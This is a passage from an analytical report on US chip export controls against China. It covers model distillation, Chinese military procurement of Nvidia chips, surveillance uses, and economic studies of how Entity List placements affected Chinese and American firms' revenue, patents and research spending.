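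Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes less computing power than discovering good answers through trial and error. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models." Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. Distillation would also help explain why Chinese models stay close behind American ones without passing them. If so, American companies could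 widen the gap by protecting their models better, without any change to the chip rules.

National totals also overstate the difference in computing power that each country can devote to its best model. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers, while a Chinese developer can concentrate scarce chips, including rented or smuggled ones, on a single training run. The shortage then leads to slower service, fewer experiments and higher costs. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 15 points higher.

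Computing power may matter more as AI takes over more of AI research. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. A company with more chips can run more of these AI researchers, so the gap in hardware could widen the gap in models. According to Rhodium Group, the central dispute over the controls is whether the first country to automate AI research would gain a lasting lead. Advocates of strict enforcement expect that it would, while opponents such as Jensen Huang expect ordinary, gradual progress.

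### Whether scarcity encouraged efficient and open models

Critics argue that the controls led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 toward methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. They also studied how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied language-model projects to work on them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American developers.

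The difference between the two groups is small, about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks. The study also shows only an association. The Chinese government was promoting open-source software before the controls, and Chinese companies had a commercial reason to give models away, since few foreign customers would otherwise have tried them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI development to both the constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities.

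Scarcity probably made efficiency more urgent, as DeepSeek's work on data transfer suggests. But efficient methods spread beyond China. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about the same as R1 on Epoch AI's index, with only slightly more computing power. An American company that combines the same methods with many more chips can stay ahead. Open models may be the more lasting consequence, because through them Chinese developers gain users and influence abroad that an American lead in computing power does not take away.

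### Supercomputers

The October 2022 rule also restricted supercomputers, which weapons laboratories use for simulations. The effect of this restriction is hard to measure because China largely stopped submitting its best machines to the TOP500, the public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The number of Chinese systems on the list fell from 173 in June 2022 to 63 in November 2024, mainly because their owners stopped reporting new ones.

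In June 2022 the American machine Frontier became the first on the Top500 list to exceed one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops. Two Chinese machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, had reportedly passed that speed in 2021 using Chinese-designed processors. Their owners kept them off the list, probably to avoid more sanctions. Both Chinese machines predated the October 2022 rule and were about ten times as fast as its threshold for a supercomputer. The rule could make such machines harder to maintain or replace, but the lack of newer Chinese entries on the list could equally reflect a shortage of chips or continued secrecy.

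## The Chinese military's access to advanced chips

BIS restricted chip exports to all of China mainly to slow China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA keeps its weapons programs secret but publishes many of its purchasing requests, partly to attract commercial suppliers.

### Studies of procurement records

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a particular model of AI chip. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies.

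| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | Rule that restricted it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

These figures count documents rather than chips. They cover all seven years, so some of the A100 records probably date from before October 2022. The total of 177 therefore does not measure evasion. The 58 H100 records are better evidence of evasion, because Nvidia had barely begun shipping that chip when BIS restricted it.

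In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied a broader set of documents, more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to combine data from many sensors, find ships and submarines, and help commanders make decisions. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

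In a related CSET analysis, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. The requests covered both export-controlled and uncontrolled chips.

The PLA also asks for DeepSeek's models by name in procurement documents. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of these documents over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Taiwan News (2025), citing Reuters, gives a lower count of about a dozen tenders that year. McFaul and Bresnick describe one PLA unit's request for a DeepSeek model to use for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison, and another request for a system to control a group of unmanned vehicles.

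### What a tender proves

Unlike a military unit's request for a chip, a contract award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), WireScreen's records include contract awards but do not document final delivery. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, nevertheless told the newspaper that the records showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That inference is plausible, but the records alone do not prove it.

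The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a contract worth about $117,000 that the Chinese company Sitonholy won in 2022 to supply accelerators to a unit of the Cyberspace Force, the PLA's cyberwarfare branch. Sitonholy was then an Nvidia partner. No record shows whether it delivered the accelerators. The Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernization.

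The documents could exaggerate or understate the military's access. They show the same unmet need twice when a buyer reissues a failed tender, but they omit classified contracts, and buyers sometimes disguise their purchases. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes restricted chips included in large orders for many products. WireScreen found military units asking for Chinese-brand servers with Nvidia chips inside. CSET's findings are also hard for outsiders to check because the requests are no longer online and CSET does not cite individual documents.

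### Weapons laboratories and military universities

Some of the buyers work on the weapons that BIS named in 2022. The New York Times reports that units that simulate nuclear explosions sought Nvidia chips. An earlier Times investigation, which The Decoder summarized, linked banned chips to Chinese research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters. For that investigation, C4ADS (2024) searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips after October 2022.

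The largest contract in WireScreen's study was for a computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which BIS put on the Entity List in 2015. The cluster has 474 nodes, or separate computers, and cost about $55 million. If every node held eight A100 accelerators, the cluster would have 3,792 of them and a 64-bit speed of 37 to 74 petaflops, depending on the type of calculation. That would still be below the 100-petaflop minimum in the October 2022 rule's definition of a supercomputer. The cluster may have far fewer accelerators, since many clusters have only a few per node or none.

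Chinese universities with military ties have bought restricted chips in small quantities. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports in *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (2026) that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought eight A100s in July 2025. Beihang University, which does aerospace and defense research, bought four in March 2026.

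Others wanted newer chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity school at Northwestern Polytechnical University was trying to rent H200s. Some military requests have little to do with weapons. According to NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips*, the PLA's Air Force Medical University issued a tender for eight H200s to train a language model for medical work.

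Many of these organizations were on the Entity List before 2022, but a Chinese distributor could legally import A100s for ordinary customers and quietly pass some on to them. Listings also failed to stop direct sales. The Congressional Research Service reports that the American company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales of chip design software to NUDT between 2015 and 2021. The country-wide rules ended legal imports of chips like the A100, so distributors supplying the military had to rely on smuggled chips or older inventory.

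### How much computing military work needs

Most weapons do not use the kind of chip the rules restrict. Missiles and radars need processors that tolerate heat, vibration and sometimes radiation, and their designers often keep a proven chip for many years. China can make these processors with older manufacturing processes. In the October 2022 rule, BIS argued that newer designs matter too, because GAAFET transistors are naturally resistant to radiation and would suit military satellites. That could affect future systems, but it does not make existing weapons dependent on GAAFET chips.

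Simulating a nuclear explosion or the airflow around a hypersonic missile takes much more computing, mostly with 64-bit numbers. But the amount that American weapons designers once found useful can now be bought cheaply. In 2005 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory installed ASC Purple, a supercomputer of about 100 teraflops, to simulate nuclear weapons in three dimensions. Harbin's eight A100s have a combined 64-bit speed of 78 to 156 teraflops, but at most 640 gigabytes of memory, compared with Purple's 50 terabytes. They could not run the same full simulations, but they could handle smaller parts of the problem.

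China's weapons laboratories may also have access to the country's two exascale supercomputers, which predate the rules, use Chinese-designed processors, and are about 10,000 times as fast as Purple. More computing power would let designers run finer simulations and compare more designs, but China still had the means to simulate weapons after the rules took effect.

A small supply of advanced chips is least useful for training a leading language model. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Sixteen chips running at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s would take about 20 years to repeat the official training run for V3. The laboratory instead planned to use existing DeepSeek and Alibaba models to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. The DeepSeek version had 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each.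 Two H100s can hold it in memory, so sixteen could run eight copies.

The Chinese military could start running models for planning or intelligence on a few chips and add more as the number of users grows. Six of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs have enough memory for DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per parameter, so a headquarters could run it without any American chips. Analyzing video and sensor data from thousands of sources at once would take many more chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that combining sensor data, running language models and supporting decisions all need advanced computing, but that many computer vision tasks, such as recognizing a target in an image, do not.

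Some cyber operations also need only a few chips. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit sought four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Each guess is independent, so chips can divide the work without exchanging much data, and fast gaming cards also do it well.

Accounts differ on how many AI chips the PLA needs. Mulvenon (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military, told a Senate subcommittee that the PLA was building its command systems around AI and needed "vast amounts of AI chips, data centers, and compute." He said the PLA was designing American chips into its systems because they performed better and used less power. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically use 100,000 chips or more, far more than the numbers in the PLA's requests. He said China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs,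 "with millions to spare."

Rizzo's comparison is a good argument that the PLA is not training its own frontier models on Nvidia chips. Smaller purchases could still be useful, since simulation, code-breaking and running models need far fewer chips. The claim of "millions to spare" is also hard to believe, because Chinese AI companies are short of chips, but the government could put the military first. A tenth of the 600,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026 would be 60,000 chips, many times what the NUDT cluster could hold.

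### How a national shortage could reach the military

The PLA also relies on civilian AI. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech recognition company iFlytek. A chip shortage could therefore hold back the PLA by weakening or delaying those companies' next models, even if smugglers fill the PLA's own small chip orders.

The military also rents computing. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had awarded the Chinese company Paratera a contract for computing time worth about $2.8 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 1.4 million chip-hours, half as many as DeepSeek used for V3's official training run. A national chip shortage raises the price of such rentals, but export officials can't block them by stopping a shipment, because the chips stay in the commercial data center.

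How much a delay in civilian AI sets back the PLA depends on how quickly it could have used the better model. Cheung and Lau describe military researchers who praise DeepSeek for running on less advanced Huawei chips, but also some who warn that DeepSeek's V3 model can propose overly aggressive target assignments and become unreliable on a poor network. If testing and training take years, getting a model six months earlier may not put it into service that much sooner. A shortage of chips would matter more once the PLA had a working system that it could improve just by installing a better model or adding chips.

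### What US agencies have reported

The Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), contains the clearest official statement of an effect. The department judged that limited access to high-performance AI chips "constrained" China's AI sector in 2024, and described how Chinese companies were getting around this with stockpiles, shell companies and more efficient software. Its judgment was about the whole AI sector, and it did not estimate how much the constraint had delayed the PLA.

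The department described much of the military AI that Chinese companies advertised in 2024 as either aspirational or modest. Unmanned systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets, steer them remotely or provide extensive guidance. Either a shortage of computing power in the PLA or immature software could explain these limits. The department also wrote that the PLA was still developing its doctrine for AI warfare.

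The department reported fewer signs of trouble in China's weapons programs. China had the world's leading arsenal of hypersonic missiles and was still improving it. Its stock of nuclear warheads stayed in the low 600s through 2024 as production slowed, but the department still expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

The slowdown in warhead production is poor evidence that the export controls worked. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon says China's nuclear warhead growth slows, commits to stabilizing tensions* (2025), nuclear specialist Tong Zhao suggests other possible reasons for it: Beijing may feel less threatened by the United States, or may be reforming its missile force after a corruption scandal. Building more warheads of an existing design also depends more on nuclear material and factories than on new simulations.

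Other assessments describe China's progress but don't isolate the role of chips. In 2025, US intelligence agencies reported that China was making "steady but uneven" progress on capabilities it could use to seize Taiwan, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. In their 2026 assessment, they called China the "most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* (2025) found that the PLA had advanced significantly despite purges of its leaders.

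Omissions from these reports are weak evidence that the rules had no effect. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the Defense Department changed the report's format to focus on new information rather than repeat old assessments. The department's 2025 report also mainly covers 2024, only two years after the first rule, while a major weapon can take a decade to develop.

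Officials have continued to treat the chips as militarily useful. The Congressional Research Service cites a February 2026 report that State Department concerns had complicated the review of H200 sales, because the department wanted confirmation that China would not use the chips for military purposes. That would be hard to confirm, because BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China.

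### Surveillance and human rights

BIS also wanted to limit the use of AI to monitor Chinese citizens. Chinese police had built large camera networks well before 2022, and recognizing faces takes much less computing than training AI models. A standard image-recognition network needs about 8 billion operations per picture. Nvidia's T4, a small data center chip from 2018 that falls below every limit in the 2023 rules, can perform 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Even at a third of that speed, it could process about 2,700 pictures a second.

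Newer surveillance tools may need more computing power. Cheung and Lau describe Chinese proposals to use DeepSeek to analyze faces, vehicles and crowds together, and to predict unrest from traffic, online behavior and population data. Most police applications were still pilots in 2025, and officers mainly used the models to draft documents and do other basic tasks. Probasco and colleagues also found PLA requests for face and gait recognition and for tools to recover deleted data.

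A shortage of computing power could slow the spread of these tools. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* calls a lack of computing infrastructure and energy a bottleneck for government AI in many parts of China. This is the best available sign that scarcity might limit surveillance, but poorer local governments might lack that infrastructure even without the export controls.

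Spending figures do not show whether surveillance fell, either. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported a sharp rise in domestic security spending in 2025. The Defense Department put the central government's increase for 2024 at less than 1 percent, but noted that local governments pay for much of the work. Neither figure measures how many people the authorities monitored, or how closely. The rules may have kept some American chips out of police systems, but there is no good evidence that they reduced surveillance.

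### Whether the rules hindered the military

The best evidence that the controls restricted the Chinese military's access to advanced chips is in the same procurement records that show continuing demand. WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages. After the 2022 and 2023 controls, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, struggled to buy American AI hardware and had to reissue some tenders in another form. Military buyers lowered their technical requirements and turned to shell companies. Costello told The New York Times that the PLA took about a year to adapt.

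Military buyers also kept asking for Nvidia chips while Beijing was promoting domestic ones, which suggests the Chinese chips were not a full substitute. Without the rules, those buyers could probably have obtained H100s and later Blackwell chips through ordinary Chinese distributors, in larger numbers and without paying smugglers. Chinese cloud companies would have had more computing power to rent to the military, and DeepSeek would have had more for training. The rules therefore probably had some effect.

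A skeptic could still object that nobody has publicly identified a weapon, command system or intelligence program that the rules delayed. A year of difficulty buying chips does not necessarily delay a missile by a year. The documented orders are also tiny compared with the perhaps 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. A laboratory that needs only sixteen chips can pay the markup on smuggled ones or accept Huawei's. Reuters reported that more PLA contractors claimed to use only domestic hardware in 2025, but it could not confirm this (The Jerusalem Post, 2025).

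The lack of a documented delay does not show that the rules failed, because China would keep such a delay secret and American agencies that detected one might classify the finding. Most weapons now in service also predate the rules, so their performance cannot show whether the rules worked. Evidence of failure would have to show that a program with a large need for computing got enough of it on time. Public records come close to showing this for programs with small needs, such as password cracking or running an existing model, but they do not show whether the PLA got enough for projects that need thousands of advanced chips.

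## Statistical studies of Chinese and American firms

Economists have used company accounts, patents and share prices to estimate how US export controls affected Chinese and American firms. Their results bear on aim 5, preserving US technological leadership, and on the critics' claim that the controls sped up Chinese innovation.

Most of these studies measure what happened after BIS put a company on the Entity List, and one examines a rule from 2007. In these cases, researchers can compare the restricted company or product with a similar one that BIS left alone. The October 2022 and October 2023 rules apply to every buyer in China, so they leave few unaffected Chinese firms for comparison.

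### Sales and suppliers of Chinese firms on the Entity List

In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) report that listed companies shrank a great deal. The three economists work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. They followed 149 listed Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024 and drew their comparison group from about 115,000 unlisted companies in the same industries.

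| Measure | Average effect over five years after listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit | No significant change |
| Solvency | No significant change |

Revenue losses grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure comes only from companies that BIS listed before 2020. Revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing.

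These figures could understate or overstate the damage. Albertson and colleagues included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which leaves out any that closed quickly and makes the damage look smaller. Because the data end in 2024, this requirement also excludes the 491 Chinese organizations that BIS listed in 2023 and 2024. On the other hand, a listed company may move business to a new affiliate that BIS has not listed, so that its own revenue falls while its owners lose little. The economists could not observe such moves.

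*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, examined three BIS lists, the largest of which is the Entity List. Chinese companies on these lists lost American suppliers and added Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their suppliers outside the United States also earned more after the listings, especially those in US-allied countries.

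The two studies are compatible because a company can replace every American supplier and still get worse or more expensive parts, which would reduce what it can sell. Some customers may also avoid a listed company because they expect further trouble.

### Patents and research spending in China

Critics of the controls get their best statistical evidence from a study of an older rule. In July 2006 BIS proposed restricting sales to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses. It dropped 18 of those categories before issuing the rule in June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Its sample has about 10,400 companies and runs to 2013.

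| Outcome for importers of restricted goods | Estimated effect of the 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| Imports of these goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of these goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development (R&D) spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The affected companies did much more research but sold slightly less, so the research did not fully make up for the lost imports during these years. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods also responded, increasing their related patent applications by 361 percent from a very low base. The increase was about 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or roughly 90 a year across all 1,321 affected suppliers.

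Liu and colleagues still found a rise in patents related to the restricted goods when they tried two other methods of comparison. The rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant under one method, and the rise in total patents was no longer significant under the other. When BIS chose the 18 categories to drop, it considered their military value, the volume of US exports and whether other countries sold them. Companies that imported the dropped goods may therefore have had less need to innovate whether or not the goods were restricted.

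In the preliminary draft *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found a similar response to the Entity List. They report that listed Chinese companies spent more on research and filed more patents, as did their Chinese suppliers and unlisted companies that imported the same products from the United States. Albertson and colleagues cite four other studies that found more innovation after listing.

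In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. They matched companies that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories, drawing both groups from about 28,000 Chinese companies that regularly filed patents. Listing reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent after they adjusted for quality, which they measured by how often later patents cited each one.

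The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. After listing, these companies collaborated less with Americans and filed fewer patents. Listed companies without American partners filed somewhat more patents than before. The decline was smaller among companies that already held many patents.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. If a company goes from filing 10 patents a year with average citations to filing 12 that each get 70 percent as many, its patent count rises by 20 percent but its quality-adjusted output falls by 16 percent. The study of the 2007 rule also counted utility models, a type of Chinese patent that gets a lighter examination, while the World Bank paper left them out. This explains only some of the difference, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase in granted invention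 patents, which are more demanding, and Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that invention patents rose in particular.

The effects of government support are harder to separate from those of the controls. In 2006, just before the 2007 rule took effect, China began a 15-year science and technology plan that promoted domestic innovation. If the plan favored the same products that BIS restricted, some of the extra research would have happened without the rule. Research funded by subsidies after a company was placed on the Entity List is an effect of the listing if officials gave the money because of it, but not if the company would have received the money anyway under an existing program.

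BIS also tends to list successful companies. In the MITRE study, listed companies had about five times the average revenue of unlisted ones before they were listed. A large company whose research was already expanding would probably file more patents after listing, whatever the effect of the controls. Matching companies by their patent histories, as the World Bank economists did, reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it, because BIS may know about promising work that has not yet produced patents.

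The studies also omit some relevant companies. Share-price studies can include only publicly traded companies, which leaves out Huawei. The World Bank paper includes private companies but excludes any with fewer than three years of patenting. This omits some companies that began to innovate only because they lost American supplies, which is the response critics predict.

The studies may also describe different kinds of loss. Importers in 2007 lost products, which gave them and their suppliers a reason to develop replacements. The listed companies in the World Bank paper lost research partners, which made new work harder. An earlier study by Han, Jiang and Mei supports this kind of distinction. According to Liu, Ruan and Zheng, it found that innovation in a field fell when restrictions covered the technologies the field builds on, and rose when they covered the fields that use its technology.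 The New York Fed economists cite the study as evidence that controls boosted Chinese innovation, while the World Bank economists cite it as evidence of harm.

### What the studies imply for the 2022 and 2023 rules

Putting one company on the Entity List affects it differently from a rule that covers the whole country, because its customers can switch to an unlisted Chinese rival that still buys American parts. Suppose two companies each sell 100 units, BIS lists one, and 30 of its sales move to the other. The listed company now sells 70 units and its rival 130, so comparing their sales would suggest that the listing caused a 46 percent loss, although China's total has not changed. Under the 2022 rule, neither company could buy the restricted chips, so customers would have had less reason to switch.

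The products also differ. An Entity List placement usually covers ordinary parts and software too, and replacements for those are much easier to develop than substitutes for an H100 or an EUV machine, so the 2007 results may not apply to the most advanced products. Albertson and colleagues write that their analysis does not cover the product-based controls the United States has used for AI chips.

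The sample for the 2007 rule ends in 2013 and the World Bank's patent data end in 2021, so neither covers the 2022 and 2023 rules. The Joint Research Centre's trade study does cover the October 2022 rule, but it measures exports of chips and equipment rather than innovation. The firm-level studies make it plausible that the 2022 and 2023 rules encouraged some Chinese companies to do more research, but they do not reliably show how much more, or whether that research produced better chips.

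### Losses of American suppliers

The New York Fed paper also measures what listings cost the Chinese companies' American suppliers. From 10 days before each announcement to 20 days after it, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than standard models predicted. That implies an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, or about $130 billion across 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

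The total is a rough estimate of what investors expected to lose, and companies did not lose that much in sales. The economists multiplied the average loss per supplier, $857 million, by the number of suppliers. That average loss was 2.5 percent of market value, which implies an average company worth about $34 billion. If the largest companies' shares fell by a smaller percentage than small companies' shares, the true total would be lower.

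The suppliers' accounts show that investors had reason to worry. Compared with similar American companies that exported to unlisted Chinese customers, the suppliers lost 8.6 percent of their revenue and 7.1 percent of their employees. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. Capital investment did not clearly change.

American suppliers also cut more ties than the law required. They were 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell to listed ones. Over the next three years, they did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for the loss.

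More recent surveys suggest that such losses continued. In August 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, surveyed its members about export licenses. Of the companies with delayed applications, 82 percent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus. That fits the prediction by some commenters on the 2022 rule that buyers would "design out" American products. But the council's members want faster licensing, and the survey covered many products besides chips. *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds* (Seth, 2026) describes another council survey, which reported lost sales but attributed them to tariffs as well as export controls.

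### American research during the AI boom

Lost sales threaten US leadership mainly if they lead companies to spend less on R&D. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no sign of this among 30 leading chip companies, most of them American. It used the companies' statements to investors to identify which ones the October 2022 rule affected. From the two years before the rule to the two years after, R&D spending rose 68 percent at the affected companies and 27 percent at the others.

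These spending figures do not show that the rule helped the companies. The restricted chips were the ones AI developers wanted most, so the companies the rule affected gained most from the AI boom. They might have spent more if they could have sold freely to China. CSIS chose its 30 companies from a stock index as of September 2024, after the period it studied, which would exclude any company that had declined enough to drop out of the index. Patent data for the period were not yet available.

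Other evidence on American innovation is less favorable. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that patents held by American suppliers of listed companies lost value and received fewer citations. The World Bank economists found no general decline among American companies in the technology fields that BIS targeted, but those with Chinese research partners filed fewer patents. The chip companies in the CSIS study may have avoided such damage because demand for their products was growing fast.

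The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, projected much larger losses in *Decoupling Risks* (2025). Its model starts from 2024, when American chip companies sold $77 billion of chips in China, and calculates what they would lose in the first year of each of several hypothetical restrictions.

| Share of Chinese sales lost | Revenue lost | R&D lost | Industry jobs lost |
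|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $77 billion | $14 billion | More than 80,000 |
| 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion | More than 40,000 |
| 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion | About 20,000 |
| 10% | $8 billion | $1 billion | More than 8,000 |

ITIF calculated its R&D figures by assuming that American chip companies would cut R&D by 17.7 percent of any revenue they lost, which is the share of revenue they spent on R&D in 2024. The companies in the CSIS study could instead pay for research from fast-growing sales elsewhere. ITIF also assumed that the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign companies could take over all the lost business, but the 2022 and 2023 rules did use it for AI chips.

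Even on these assumptions, American companies would lose much more than Chinese companies would gain. Chinese companies would pick up only $9 billion of the $77 billion at first, while South Korean companies would gain $21 billion. After five years without Chinese sales, the American share of the world chip market would be 38 percent instead of 48 percent, and China's would be 7.5 percent instead of 6.3 percent.

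The AI boom has so far outweighed losses of this size. By late 2026, Nvidia's data center business was taking in $77 billion, the loss in ITIF's worst case, in a little over two months. American toolmakers' sales to China also grew between 2022 and 2024. The boom would have happened without the rules, so the rules may still have cost American companies money. But the boom makes it unlikely that the rules have left American chip companies short of money for research.

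Research spending from 2022 to 2024 could not show the longer-term risk from Chinese competitors that grow in a protected home market. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining them with sustained investment in US innovation.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance

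Critics argue that the controls helped convince Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency was, as Tech Policy Press put it, "no longer optional." In *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, Hale (September 2026) reported on research that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Some Chinese suppliers did benefit. The New York Fed paper shows listed companies turning to them, and Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that their share prices rose when BIS listed their customers. But those suppliers can benefit while China's chip industry as a whole is worse off without better American products.

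China's self-reliance policy also predates the controls, since its national chip policy dates from 2014. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts state funding for the industry at well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. That total includes money the government committed after the controls, so it cannot show how much the controls increased state funding.

China rapidly expanded its capacity to make older types of chip, which the controls restricted least. Between 2014 and 2025, this capacity grew four times as fast as world demand and reached about half the world total, according to CSIS. Some buyers chose domestic chips because they feared future controls, but CSIS also credits government pressure and the chips' improving quality.

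The self-reliance policy also extends well beyond chips. Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* describes state intervention spreading to industrial equipment, basic inputs and finished products across the economy. American chip controls can hardly explain a program that broad, though they may have made chips a higher priority within it.

China's increased effort has not yet made it self-reliant in chips. By ITIF's figures, Chinese chip companies earned $28 billion worldwide in 2024, while China's demand for chips was $151 billion. Even if those companies had sold everything at home, they would have met less than a fifth of that demand. Electronics360 reports that TrendForce judges the equipment controls to be still significantly limiting China's capacity for advanced chips, although they have also encouraged domestic development. TrendForce analyst Joanne Chiang expects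 steady improvement over five years rather than a sudden leap.

The controls therefore probably made Chinese companies buy and develop domestic products sooner than they otherwise would have. The evidence does not show that China's most advanced chips are better than they would have been with free access to foreign machines, and SMIC's slow progress suggests they are worse. Economists could test the effect on innovation more directly by repeating the 2007 method with products just above and just below the 2022 thresholds. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, so by December 2026 the published applications cover more than two and a half years after the first rule.
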